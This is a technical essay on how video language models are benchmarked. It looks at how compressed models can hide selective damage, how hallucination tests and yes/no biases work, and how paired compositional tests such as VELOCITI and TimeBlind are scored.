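The defence works for ordinary models because their skills tend to rise and fall together, but it doesn't apply when a change removes one skill and leaves the others intact.

With a score of 61.5%, the damaged LLaVA-Video-7B from the worked example would still rank above two other open models of the same size, Qwen2-VL-7B at 60.6% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B at 59.0%. Those two answer about 37% of the order-dependent questions correctly, while the damaged model can only guess. The ranking of all six models would not change, but it would now be misleading about how well they answer order-dependent questions. Kim and colleagues argue that token pruning can cause this kind of selective damage by discarding the visual tokens that carry fine detail.

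Research on other kinds of compression shows that a model can get worse on particular inputs while its average score stays steady. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed weights from image classifiers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the compressed models behaved very differently on a small subset of images, where performance suffered systematically more than on the rest.

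Language models show a related effect. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less, while the share of answers that changed ("flips") could reach 13.6%. For *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different sets of questions right.

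Flips are weaker evidence for the third premise than Hooker's result. A model may change its answer because it was nearly undecided between two options, and flips spread evenly across question types would not indicate the loss of a particular skill. These experiments show that an average score can stay steady despite selective damage, but they don't show that pruning visual tokens causes such damage, because none of them removed visual tokens from a video model.

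Even a stricter statistical test of the overall score can miss a large loss on one type of question. Singh proposes that developers declare a margin in advance and then test whether the compressed model stays within it. With a typical rate of disagreement between the two models, confirming a margin of ±2 points takes about 1,855 questions, so Video-MME is large enough. But a 2-point overall loss could still include a 14.6-point loss on the order-dependent questions, which would lower LLaVA-Video-7B's score on them from 42.6% to 28.0%, close to chance.

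### How far to trust the sorting

The worked example depends on VBenchComp's shares of each question type, which come from two models released in 2024. Song and colleagues point out that stronger models can get more from the text and from single frames. Sorting the questions again with today's models would probably move some into the text type and assign a type to many that were too hard for the older models.

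Independent work supports VBenchComp's estimate that 31.15% of Video-MME questions can be answered from text alone. Ok and Lee counted a question as answerable from text if at least half of their eight models got it right with blank grey frames, and arrived at 31.3%. The estimates agree less closely elsewhere, with 36.6% against 27.2% on LongVideoBench, and even where the totals match, the two methods may have picked different questions.

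Lucky guesses affect the order-dependent type most, because only one of the two models has to get the question right with the frames in order. If both models made a new random guess each time on a four-option question, the chance that at least one would be right with ordered frames and then wrong after shuffling would be between 26% and 41%, depending on whether one failed shuffle is enough to count. Real models often repeat the same guess, so the true figure is probably lower. But some of the 371 questions were probably classified as order-dependent by luck, so the real share could be smaller than 13.74%.

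The share could also be larger, since the "other" type may contain order-dependent questions that both models got wrong. Ok and Lee found that 25.6% of Video-MME questions needed vision and were sensitive to the choice of frames. Sensitivity to frame choice isn't the same as dependence on order, and their method also misses cases. A human annotator checked 100 questions from six benchmarks and judged that 48% of those the method had classed as insensitive to frame choice needed information about time.

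Frame order is also only one kind of detail. Feng and colleagues give a question about the speed on a car's dashboard as an example that can be answered from shuffled frames. Reading the digits still requires sharp vision, and a model that couldn't make out small text would fail the question. The 13.74% therefore doesn't estimate how much of Video-MME tests fine-grained perception.

Even accuracy on a single question type can hide differences between models. Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL have similar scores on TempCompass, but they responded differently when Rahman reversed the frames of TVBench clips and kept the position indices in their original order. When asked which way an object moved, Molmo2-8B gave the original direction 67% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-8B gave the reversed direction 65% of the time.

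Some of the types are also very small. EgoSchema has only 45 order-dependent questions, on which Qwen2-VL-7B scored 37.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B 46.7%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen2-VL has a weaker grasp of time, but the gap is 17 right answers against 21. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual standard error is too small for samples of this size and recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. The Wilson interval is 25% to 52% for Qwen2-VL and 33% to 61% for LLaVA-Video. Comparing the models question by question wouldn't establish a difference either. Even if they disagreed on only four questions and LLaVA-Video was right on all of them, two equally good models would disagree that way, with one or the other right on all four, 12.5% of the time.

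The same breakdown better supports the team's other claim about these two models, that Qwen2-VL's higher overall score on EgoSchema comes mostly from text. Qwen2-VL answered 20 more of the 500 questions correctly than the other model, and 17 of those 20 were text-answerable.

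## Hallucination tests and what they reveal about perception

The argument's fourth premise is that models do much worse on tests where coarse cues don't help. Hallucination tests measure whether a model affirms things the video doesn't show. They are an imperfect check on this premise because a model can fail one for reasons unrelated to perception, or pass one without perceiving fine details.

### Hallucination, omission, ignorance and error

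A video language model hallucinates when it states or affirms something that the video does not show. If a woman in a clip lifts a cup, looks into it and puts it down, "She drinks her coffee" is a hallucination. Leaving out the cup is an omission, which makes the description incomplete but not false. The reply "I can't tell what she did with the cup" is neither a hallucination nor an omission.

Ordinary error is harder to separate from hallucination. A model that misreads a blurry 66 on a dashboard as 55 has also stated something the video doesn't show. The useful distinction is whether the mistake came from misreading poor evidence or from filling in what usually happens. The answer alone rarely reveals which, and benchmarks that grade only the answer count both as hallucinations.

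Some wrong answers come from missing knowledge. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the video, from factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. Only faithfulness bears directly on perception, since a model may detect every dancer at a festival and still name the wrong festival.

Video captions need separate scores for hallucination and omission, because a model can reduce one by increasing the other. The caption "A person is in a kitchen" may contain no hallucination but omit nearly everything in the video. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025), a test of video captions, therefore reports both rates. If pruning made a model's captions vaguer, its hallucination rate could stay flat or even fall, so that rate alone could miss the loss of detail.

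### Never encoded, or encoded and overridden

A model can get a detail wrong because its encoder never captured it, or because the language model received the information but relied on learned expectations instead. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) argue that both happen in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. Their workshop paper evaluates 11 models with five kinds of test: camera motion, scenes split across frames, false claims by the user, questions whose wording suggests an answer, and events that defy expectation.

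The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal vectors, to find where information is lost. They probed only models in the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL family. The table shows the probes' accuracy at successive stages.

| Stage | Video forward or reversed (chance 50%) | Type of camera motion (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
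| Early layers of the language model | 66 to 68% | 32 to 37% |
| Late layers of the language model | 51 to 53% | 32 to 37% |

A video's direction of time can be read from the model's representations right after the encoder but is almost gone by the late layers, which Sethuraman and colleagues interpret as overriding. Camera motion is hard to read even right after the encoder, which they interpret as a failure to encode it.

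The probes do not establish that expectations override visual information. A late layer prepares the next word, so it may drop the direction of time because predicting that word doesn't require it. The encoder also captures some of the camera-motion signal, since its 39.3% is 14 points above chance, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

A more direct test is to change the video and measure the effect on the output. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-token predictions with the real video and with a blank one, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 4.27 with a neutral question, but fell to 0.48 when the question listed the steps of an omelette recipe and then asked for the last action. This shows that the wording of a question can make the video nearly irrelevant to the model's prediction,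 though not that the model perceived a conflicting detail and ignored it.

The larger models have similar trouble. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames. People detected 93.0% of the spatial anomalies and 97.0% of the temporal ones. When the video was entirely black and the question implied a familiar sequence of actions, Gemini responded correctly only 8.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. A black video contains no detail to perceive, so those failures are hallucinations and aren't evidence about fine-grained perception.

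### EventHallusion: rare events and misleading questions

*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed around the second cause. It has 400 mostly short videos from the internet, with 409 yes/no questions and 302 requests for open-ended descriptions. One group of videos shows a rare event throughout, another mixes common and rare events, and the third shows a common event but comes with questions about a different one.

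In one mixed video, a woman paddles on a board and then falls into the water. The yes/no question is "Did any accident or anything unexpected happen in this video?" and the right answer is yes. The model must also describe the video in detail, and GPT-4o judges whether the description matches the event.

A model could score at least 52.8% on this test without using the video, by always answering "no". The questions in the rare group (114) and the misleading group (102) ask about plausible events that don't happen, so "no" is the right answer to at least 216 of the 409 questions. Four of the eight open models tested scored below 52.8%.

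The true figure is probably higher, because some of the 193 questions about mixed videos also have "no" as the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many, but one model's results allow a rough estimate. ShareGPT4Video got 91% of the 216 "no" questions wrong, presumably by answering "yes", but scored 67.9% on the mixed videos. If it answered "yes" about as readily there, between 65% and 72% of the mixed questions have "yes" as the answer. Always answering "no" would then score 66% to 69% overall, compared with 64.8% for the best open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

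GPT-4o did far better on the yes/no part, scoring 91.9%, so a leading model of 2024 had already nearly solved it. But only 48.0% of its descriptions passed. Hallucination can't explain the whole gap, because a description that mentions the paddling but leaves out the fall would also fail.

Rare events also differ from small details because they can be easy to see. In a clip of a sheep riding a skateboard, for example, the sheep may fill the frame throughout. If a model describes the sheep as standing in a street, its expectations about sheep are a likelier explanation than blurred perception. A model that describes the sheep correctly may also have needed only one frame to do so.

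A control test by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two video models matched people on questions about which objects appear in the benchmark's videos, but did much worse than people on questions about the events. The models evidently recognized the objects but could still have missed the motion that connected them, so the control doesn't rule out a perceptual failure. EventHallusion is best read as a test of resistance to expectations that also measures fine-grained perception to an unknown extent. This matters for the argument about pruning because Kim and colleagues use EventHallusion as one of their fine-grained tests.

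### Why yes/no tests need pairs

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs its questions so that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. One question in each pair describes something true of the video and the other something false, and the model earns credit only if it answers both correctly. The benchmark has 1,800 questions about 948 videos and covers both invented content that contradicts the video and claims that the video can't confirm.

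If a model answers a fraction a of the true questions correctly and a fraction b of the false ones, and its errors are independent, its scores are

single-question accuracy = (a + b)/2, pair accuracy = ab.

A model that says "yes" too readily might answer 95% of questions correctly when the right answer is "yes" but only 30% when it is "no". If each pair contains one question of each kind and the model's answers are independent, it gets 62.5% of single questions right but only 28.5% of pairs. Flipping a coin gets 25% of pairs right on average, and always giving the same answer gets none.

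Pair scoring can change the verdict on a method. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, tried to reduce hallucination without retraining. They run the model normally and again with its visual vectors altered so that it attends less to the video. If z(w) is the normal score of a candidate word and z⁻(w) its score in the altered run, the model chooses words by

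(1 + α)z(w) − αz⁻(w),

which favours words that depend on seeing the video. If a detail had never been encoded, this could not bring it back, so a real gain would be evidence that models override details they have.

LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's score rose from 32.9% to 52.2% on EventHallusion but fell from 26.4% to 25.7% on VideoHallucer. Answering "no" more often could produce this pattern, because it raises scores on EventHallusion but not on VideoHallucer's balanced pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on both benchmarks, by 3.1 and 1.3 points respectively. These gains are much smaller, but they are better evidence of recovered detail.

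*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also pairs the videos. It uses 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos made with image and video generators. The two videos in each pair have nearly the same background but differ in an action, an object or the order of events. In one story template, a woman either chooses a dress or folds it, and recognising the room does not help a model tell the two videos apart.

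The main yes/no score combines two strict measures of how often a model answers a question correctly for both videos in a pair and how often it answers every question about a video correctly. The test has 4,000 yes/no questions for 2,000 videos, so random guessing should score about 25% if the questions are spread evenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2%, GPT-5-mini 29.3% and GPT-4o 27.0%. These scores are low, but people scored only 74.3%, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the generated videos or the questions.

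The same results show that a hallucination rate can be misleading. VideoChat2 had a false-positive rate of 2.1%, well below the human rate of 9.3%, but this was because it rarely answered "yes". It did so 46 percentage points less often than it should have, and its combined score was 18.5%.

The same model's bias can also reverse between benchmarks. On EventHallusion, VideoChat2 got about four in five of the "no" questions wrong, which suggests that it usually answered "yes" there. ShareGPT4Video shows the same reversal between the two benchmarks. The cause may be differences in wording or in how each team's program handled replies that didn't begin with "yes" or "no". Either way, a bias measured on one benchmark can't be used to correct the scores on another.

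### When a hallucination question is itself coarse

A yes/no question about whether an object is present can be as coarse as any multiple-choice item. *MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from a television series, includes many such questions and takes the absent objects from scenes in other kinds of places. For a clip set in a restaurant, the question might be whether it contains a bed. A model that recognises the restaurant can answer "no" without looking for a bed.

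GPT-4o answered 92.6% of these yes/no questions about objects correctly. Two weaker models had similar scores for opposite reasons. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B scored 63.0% and answered "yes" 86.3% of the time. Oryx-7B scored 68.4% and answered "yes" 22.4% of the time. Since 51.2% of the questions have "yes" as the answer, it is possible to work out what each model did:

| Model | Present objects it affirmed | Absent objects it affirmed |
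|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 98% | 74% |
| Oryx-7B | 41% | 3% |

Oryx-7B rarely hallucinated an object, but it answered "no" for more than half of the objects that were there. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B's problem was largely the yes/no format. It scored 81.4% on the multiple-choice version, where it had to pick which of four objects was present.

Other parts of the benchmark require more detail. Questions about characters range from coarse features to fine ones such as sleeves, collars and pockets, and questions about actions include distractors that describe a similar action or assign an action to the wrong person. Accuracy fell as the features became finer and the clips longer. On the hardest multiple-choice questions about characters, even InternVL2.5-78B, one of the two strongest models tested, scored below 70%. In long clips, models also have to find the right moment, so the decline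 doesn't reflect fine-grained perception alone.

### What the newest models get wrong

*Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Zha and colleagues, 2026) tests 39 models on OmniVCHall, a benchmark of 823 videos and 9,027 questions. About half the videos are AI-generated. Some questions concern one fact, such as an action or a camera movement, and others combine several. Some multiple-choice questions include an option such as "All others are wrong", so a model can't succeed by picking the most plausible description.

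Gemini 3 Pro came first with 77%, followed by GPT-5.2 and the largest Qwen3-VL model at 76%. People averaged 95%. Camera movement was the hardest category, which fits the weak camera signal that Sethuraman and colleagues found in Qwen's encoder. Most models did better on the generated videos than on the real ones, so artificial footage alone probably doesn't explain the low scores in *No Place to Hide*.

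Xing and colleagues also report accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those where it is "no". These are the results on real videos:

| Model | One fact, answer "yes" | One fact, answer "no" | Several facts, answer "yes" | Several facts, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-Flash-7B | 94% | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 77% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 77% | 57% | 81% |
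| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 84% | 53% | 84% |

VideoChat-Flash-7B answers "yes" to most questions, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Its accuracy is 61% on single facts and 59% on combined ones. The figures imply that about 61% and 58% of the correct answers are "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have done about as well.

Gemini 3 Pro errs in the other direction. It wrongly affirmed 16% of false descriptions whether they contained one fact or several, but it wrongly denied 47% of true descriptions with several facts, up from 32% with one. A description with several parts is true only if every part is, so one doubtful detail is enough for a "no". The extra errors on combined questions about these videos are therefore failures to confirm what the video shows, not hallucinations in the strict sense. On the generated videos, Gemini made more errors of both kinds when facts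 were combined.

*INFACT* tests for hallucination by disturbing the video. Its 9,800 questions include a faithfulness set drawn from MVBench, Video-MME and TOMATO, a test of temporal reasoning. Yang and colleagues first filtered out questions that models could answer from text. A hallucination benchmark may thus contain many of the same questions as a general one. Without the video, all 14 models scored between 26% and 31% on this set. With 16 frames, Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.4%, GPT-5.1 68.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B 55.7%.

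The team then added misleading subtitles and measured how many of each model's correct answers stayed correct. Gemini 3 Flash kept 91.4% of them and Qwen3-VL-8B kept 71.5%. Motion blur did slightly less harm to Qwen, which kept 74.4%. False subtitles can therefore change as many correct answers as blurred frames do, even when the relevant evidence is still visible.

On factuality questions where frame order matters, eight of the 12 open models never changed a right answer when Yang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the frames. The researchers call this temporal inertia, but each question requires the model to judge whether a procedure is correct or incorrect, and a model that always answered "correct" would produce the same result. One of the eight, Tarsier-34B, followed the reversed motion closely on TVBench, so an inability to register order can't be the whole explanation.

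### Hallucination scores beside general benchmark scores

If hallucination tests remove the coarse cues that general benchmarks leave in, the same model should do much worse on them. Cai and colleagues ran four unmodified open models on both kinds of test. The strongest of the four, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 53.5% on Video-MME and 60.4% on MVBench, which are general benchmarks, and 52.0% on VideoHallucer and 49.2% on EventHallusion, which are hallucination tests. The EventHallusion score combines yes/no questions and descriptions.

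If the VideoHallucer figure is the usual pair score, random guessing would score 25% on it, the same as on Video-MME. Corrected for guessing, the model's accuracy would then be 36% on VideoHallucer and 38% on Video-MME, so it performs about equally poorly on both rather than collapsing on VideoHallucer.

The tests also tend to favour the same models. In *INFACT*, accuracy on undisturbed videos had a correlation of 0.978 with the average measure of reliability under disturbance. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that *MESH* scores align with general benchmarks, and give results for six models:

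| Model | Video-MME | MESH, advanced | MESH, basic | MLVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.1% | 73.4% | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 58.7% | 83.8% | 64.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 70.6% | 70.1% | 89.5% | 74.4% |
| Aria-23B | 67.6% | 57.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 66.3% | 62.4% | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 60.2% | 54.0% | 76.7% | 65.5% |

The best and worst models on Video-MME are also the best and worst on the advanced questions in *MESH*, but the two benchmarks agree less on the models in between. GPT-4o is only 0.2 points behind InternVL2.5-78B on Video-MME, but 14.7 points behind on the advanced questions. It beats LLaVA-OneVision-72B by 5.6 points on Video-MME, but scores 3.7 points lower on the advanced questions. Neither result could be predicted from the Video-MME scores, although MLVU does rank GPT-4o last. Six models are too few to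 show how often a general score hides a weakness in detail, but these cases show that it does happen with ordinary, unpruned models.

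## Compositional tests: the same things, differently combined

"A woman hands a man a cup" and "A man hands a woman a cup" contain the same people, object and action. A model can recognise all of them in a clip and still not know which sentence is true. To know that, it needs compositional reasoning, which means understanding how objects, actions, roles and times combine. These two sentences differ in roles. Other pairs can differ in order, such as "Someone rinses a cup and then fills it" and "Someone fills a cup and then rinses it".

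Many hallucination questions are about something that isn't in the video, so a model can often answer them by recognising the setting. In a strict compositional test, everything in the false description appears in the video but is combined differently. Such a test is therefore a better check on the argument's fourth premise, that models do much worse when coarse cues don't help.

### How minimal pairs cancel coarse cues

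A minimal pair is two videos or two descriptions that differ only in the respect being tested. Suppose two videos come with the same yes/no question, and the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A model that relies only on what the videos share, such as the wording of the question or the setting, cannot tell them apart. On average, it gets half of the individual questions right, but it answers both questions correctly in at most a quarter of the pairs.

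Many compositional tests therefore use pair scoring, as VideoHallucer does. The practice comes from image research. Each item in *Winoground* (2022) has two images and two captions, and the group score counts an item as correct only if the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

A paired test removes only the cues that both items in the pair share. When a model chooses between two captions for one video, the setting doesn't help because it fits both, but one caption may sound more plausible. When a model answers one question about two videos, the question's wording doesn't help, but the videos may differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. *CompoSET* (2026), an image benchmark, therefore uses pairs of images that show the same scene and differ by a single edit. Models that had seemed competent on less tightly controlled pairs failed on these.

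*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for frame order. If the same unordered set of frames is equally likely under two answers, a model that ignores order can do no better than always giving the more common answer. A clip and its reversal meet this condition because they contain the same frames.

Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark of 55,000 questions about physical events, pairs each question with two nearly identical videos that require different answers. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports a score of 40.2% for the best model, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for chance.

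### VideoComp: choosing between two paragraphs

Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues (2025), in *VideoComp*, start from videos that people have captioned event by event, and join the captions into a paragraph. They then create a false paragraph in one of three ways:

- Reordering: Gemini 1.5 Pro shuffles the events and adds linking words so that the text still reads smoothly.
- Action replacement: Gemini 1.5 Pro swaps one action for a plausible alternative. A diver who extends his hand before diving now waves to the crowd.
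- Segment mismatch: a program crops the video to one stretch and pairs it with the text for a different, partly overlapping stretch.

In this two-option multiple-choice test, a large model receives the video and both paragraphs in random order and must reply "1" or "2", so chance is 50%. On the part of the benchmark used for large models, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70.4% on reordering, 84.2% on action replacement and 74.1% on segment mismatch.

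The team also reports a combined score, which is 43.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is the product of the three average accuracies (0.704 × 0.842 × 0.741 = 0.439), not the share of videos on which the model passed all three tests. Chance is 12.5%. Multiplying magnifies small changes, so if each accuracy fell by a twentieth of its value, the combined score would fall by about a seventh. This matters because researchers also use VideoComp to judge pruned models.

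### VELOCITI: accepting the true caption and rejecting the false one

*VELOCITI* (Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues) uses ten-second movie clips with human annotations of who does what to whom. The model classifies one caption at a time as fitting the clip or not. It gets credit only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one, so random guessing would score 25%.

The benchmark has seven tests, which differ in how the false caption departs from the true one. The Gemini 1.5 Pro scores come from a sample of 150 items per test, and the LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores come from the full set.

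| What the false caption changes | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The person, to someone not in the clip | 60.1% | 56.7% |
| The person, to someone else in the clip | 49.7% | 32.9% |
| Who did both of two actions | 36.7% | 8.0% |
| The action, to one not in the clip | 52.3% | 29.7% |
| The action, to one that someone else performs | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| The manner of the action | 43.5% | 30.6% |
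| The order of two events | 50.3% | 30.5% |
| Average | 49.3% | 32.1% |

People averaged 93.0%. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because the true caption is the same and only the source of the wrong person differs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B loses 24 points when that person is also in the clip, where the model has to connect a person with an action as well as recognise who is present. Swapped actions don't follow this pattern. The smaller model did better when the wrong action came from the same clip, perhaps because the invented actions were closer to the right one.

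*A³Bench* (2026), which covers aggressive encounters, also tests recognising things separately from connecting them. Qwen3-VL-8B, given four frames, scored 52.0% on questions about one attribute, such as the victim, and 45.0% on questions that combine two, such as the victim and the action. A different model tested without video did slightly better on the combined questions than on the single-attribute ones, so the combined questions probably weren't harder to guess.

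Saravanan and colleagues argue against putting the two captions side by side as options, partly because models tend to choose a particular position. LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose the right caption 96.5% of the time when it was option B and 28.7% of the time when it was option A. Another reason is that a model given both captions only has to pick the likelier one. In their example of a red traffic light, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for "The traffic light is red" and 0.6 for "The traffic light is green". It would pick the right option, but it would also answer "yes" if given only the green caption.

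The test format greatly affects the score. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision picked the right caption in both orders for 76.0% of items, but passed the strict test on only 43.1%. Random guessing would score 25% on both measures.

Strict scoring also has a weakness, because it mixes perception with a model's readiness to say "yes". Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted only 74.0% of the true captions, and it rejected 66.2% of the false captions paired with the ones it accepted. About half of its lost points therefore came from denying something true, much as Gemini 3 Pro did with combined descriptions on OmniVCHall. Gemini 1.5 Pro also accepted only 75.0% of true captions in a control test where the false caption came from an unrelated video. Its strict score of 49.3% is a fair measure of how reliably it judges captions, but probably understates how often it detects the difference between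 them.

### TimeBlind: two videos and two questions

*TimeBlind* varies the video and keeps the questions fixed. Each of its 600 instances has two short videos with the same people, objects and background, and two questions. In one instance, a girl walking through a park gradually speeds up in one video and gradually slows down in the other. The questions are "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?" The correct answer to each question differs between the videos, and the two questions have opposite answers within each video.

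A model solves an instance only if it answers all four combinations of video and question correctly. Guessing between two answers each time would solve 6.25% of instances. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, answered 76.2% of single questions correctly but solved only 48.2% of instances, while people solved 98.2%.

The published scores also give a more direct measure of whether a model can tell the videos apart. Let s be the share of single questions a model answers correctly, and q the share of questions it answers correctly for both videos. Because the right answers are opposites, a model that gets exactly one right must have given both videos the same answer, which happens on 2(s − q) of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, s is 76.2% and q is 60.2%, so it gave both videos the same answer on 2 × (76.2 − 60.2) = 32% of the questions.

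| | Single questions right | Instances solved | Same answer to both videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% | 38% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 31.2% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 25.8% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.8% | 19.7% | 61% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 57.8% | 9.6% | 79% |
| Coin flips | 50.0% | 6.25% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the two videos opposite answers, both wrong, on only about 8% of questions. When it fails, it usually gives both videos the same answer. *TimeBlind* attributes this pattern to models answering from the text, but a model that relied on the videos and failed to detect the difference would produce it too.

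If Gemini 3 Pro's four answers were independent, it would solve 0.762⁴, or about 34%, of instances. It solved 48.2%, so its right answers cluster. Most of the clustering probably comes from the design of the questions, since a model that sees the girl speed up can answer both questions about that video. Gemini 3 Pro answered both correctly for 66.0% of the videos. If it judged the two videos in an instance independently, it would solve 0.66², or 43.6%, of instances, which is much closer to the observed figure than 34% is. The remaining 4.6-point gap may arise because some pairs are easier than others.

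GPT-5 solved 4.5% of instances from a single frame, 1.5% from the text alone and 3.0% from shuffled frames. These scores are below 6.25% because a model that can't tell the videos apart tends to repeat its answer, which always fails. Accidental visual differences between the videos don't seem to help much either, since GPT-5 solved 45.6% of the instances with the most similar videos and 47.8% of those with the least similar.

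Luan and colleagues compared the files and found that the benchmark's 600 instances cover only 280 distinct pairs of videos, because half of the instances use yes/no questions and the other half reuse the same videos with two-option questions. The published 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro is 44% to 52%. If the model always got both versions of a pair right or both wrong, the interval would widen to about 42% to 54%, which is still far from the human score.

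### More frames and more reasoning

The main results in *TimeBlind* use one frame per second. The clips last 8.5 seconds on average, so a model gets about eight or nine frames, and a quick shake of a cup can fall between them. The paper lists the same human score at every frame rate, so people were probably not limited to the sampled frames.

Sampling five frames per second raised Gemini 3 Pro from 48.2% to 56.2%, GPT-5 from 46.3% to 51.0% and Qwen3-VL-235B from 25.8% to 35.0%. At ten frames per second, all three fell back to within about 3 points of their starting scores. The models therefore fail partly because they miss moments, but they also handle long sequences of similar frames badly. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) similarly reports that, on videos of repeated events, models did worse as the sequence grew longer, even when they received frames showing every event. Its controlled tests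 covered only two systems.

Extra reasoning before answering also helped somewhat. On a random 30% of the instances, it raised GPT-5's score from 46.7% to 50.0%, a difference of six instances. Qwen3-VL-235B gained more, rising from 25.6% to 36.1%.

### Newer models and targeted training

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are no longer the leading models. In November 2026, Luan and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-9B, a newer but small model, solved 25.0% of the instances in *TimeBlind*, about as many as the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B had solved.

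The researchers then trained the model on 4,000 artificial clips, mostly of simple moving objects, in which the answer depends on frame order. Its score rose to 42.7%. The same training with shuffled frames lowered the score by 1.7 points. When the researchers shuffled the frames of the test videos, the model trained on ordered frames fell to 10.5%, so its gain came from using frame order.

The training left the vision encoder unchanged, which suggests that much of the information was already available. To check this, Luan and colleagues used linear probes on 164 clips of objects speeding up or slowing down. Before training, a probe on Qwen3.5-9B's internal video representations distinguished the two with 84% accuracy, while the model itself chose correctly only 52% of the time. After training, the model reached 90%. A low score on a fine-grained test can therefore mean that a model isn't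 using information it has. This complicates the test of pruning, because losing a detail that the unpruned model already ignored won't lower the score.

Newer models can still fail tests scored in pairs. In *PhysMind* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of matched pairs right, slightly below the 22.9% expected from random guessing. But those questions require predicting how objects with different hidden properties will behave, so the low score may reflect weak physical reasoning rather than weak perception.

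### False captions that give themselves away

A false caption can be implausible enough for a model to reject it without the video. Saravanan and colleagues tested this with VERA, a program that rates the plausibility of text. On average, VERA rated the true caption as more plausible 58.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. They describe this average as close to random, but the rate rose to 67.6% when the false caption contained an invented action, which is not close to random.

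Without video, the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision got a strict score of 8.1%. This low score doesn't show that the captions contain no cues, because a blind model that answers "yes" to everything scores zero even if it rates the true captions as slightly more plausible.

VideoComp is probably more exposed to this problem. In one of its shuffled paragraphs, a man dives into the water before the text mentions a swimmer standing on the diving board. A reader could suspect the order is wrong without seeing the clip. Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues check that each false paragraph shares at least 80% of its words with the original, which limits the size of the edit but doesn't make the false paragraph as plausible as the original. They report no text-only score for large models, so the real chance level may be above 50%.

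Such cues can't explain why models fail, since they only make the tests easier. They matter more when researchers compare a model before and after pruning. If a model can reject a caption from its wording, discarding visual tokens won't change that answer, so the item can't reveal any damage from pruning. Benchmarks labeled temporal can have the same problem. Song and colleagues found that 6 of the 18 temporal benchmarks in their audit were vulnerable to a shortcut that used only the answer options, though 10 resisted every shortcut they tried.

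TimeCatch, the swapped-frame test by Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, avoids the problem because it has no false caption. Some of the models that had trouble detecting a swap seemed to do better when told that one had occurred and asked to locate it. The best score was 43.2%. The listed chance level of 4% to 13% appears too low, because it seems to assume a guess between any two frames when only neighbouring frames can be swapped. In a five-frame sequence, a random guess among neighbouring pairs is right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model overall, tended to name the same position wherever the swap was.

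### Whether pair scoring is too harsh

Requiring several right answers at once can make a moderate skill look like failure. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that the group score in *Winoground* does this. A model that scores image-caption pairs at random passes only one item in six. They instead add up the scores for each way of pairing the two captions with the two images, and count the item as correct if the right pairing has the higher total. This scoring raised GPT-4.1's result from 69.75% to 91.38%.

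Part of that rise is due to easier guessing, because chance on their measure is one in two. Corrected for guessing, the score still rises from 64% to 83%, so they have a point. But their method also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which someone asking a model about a single video can't supply.

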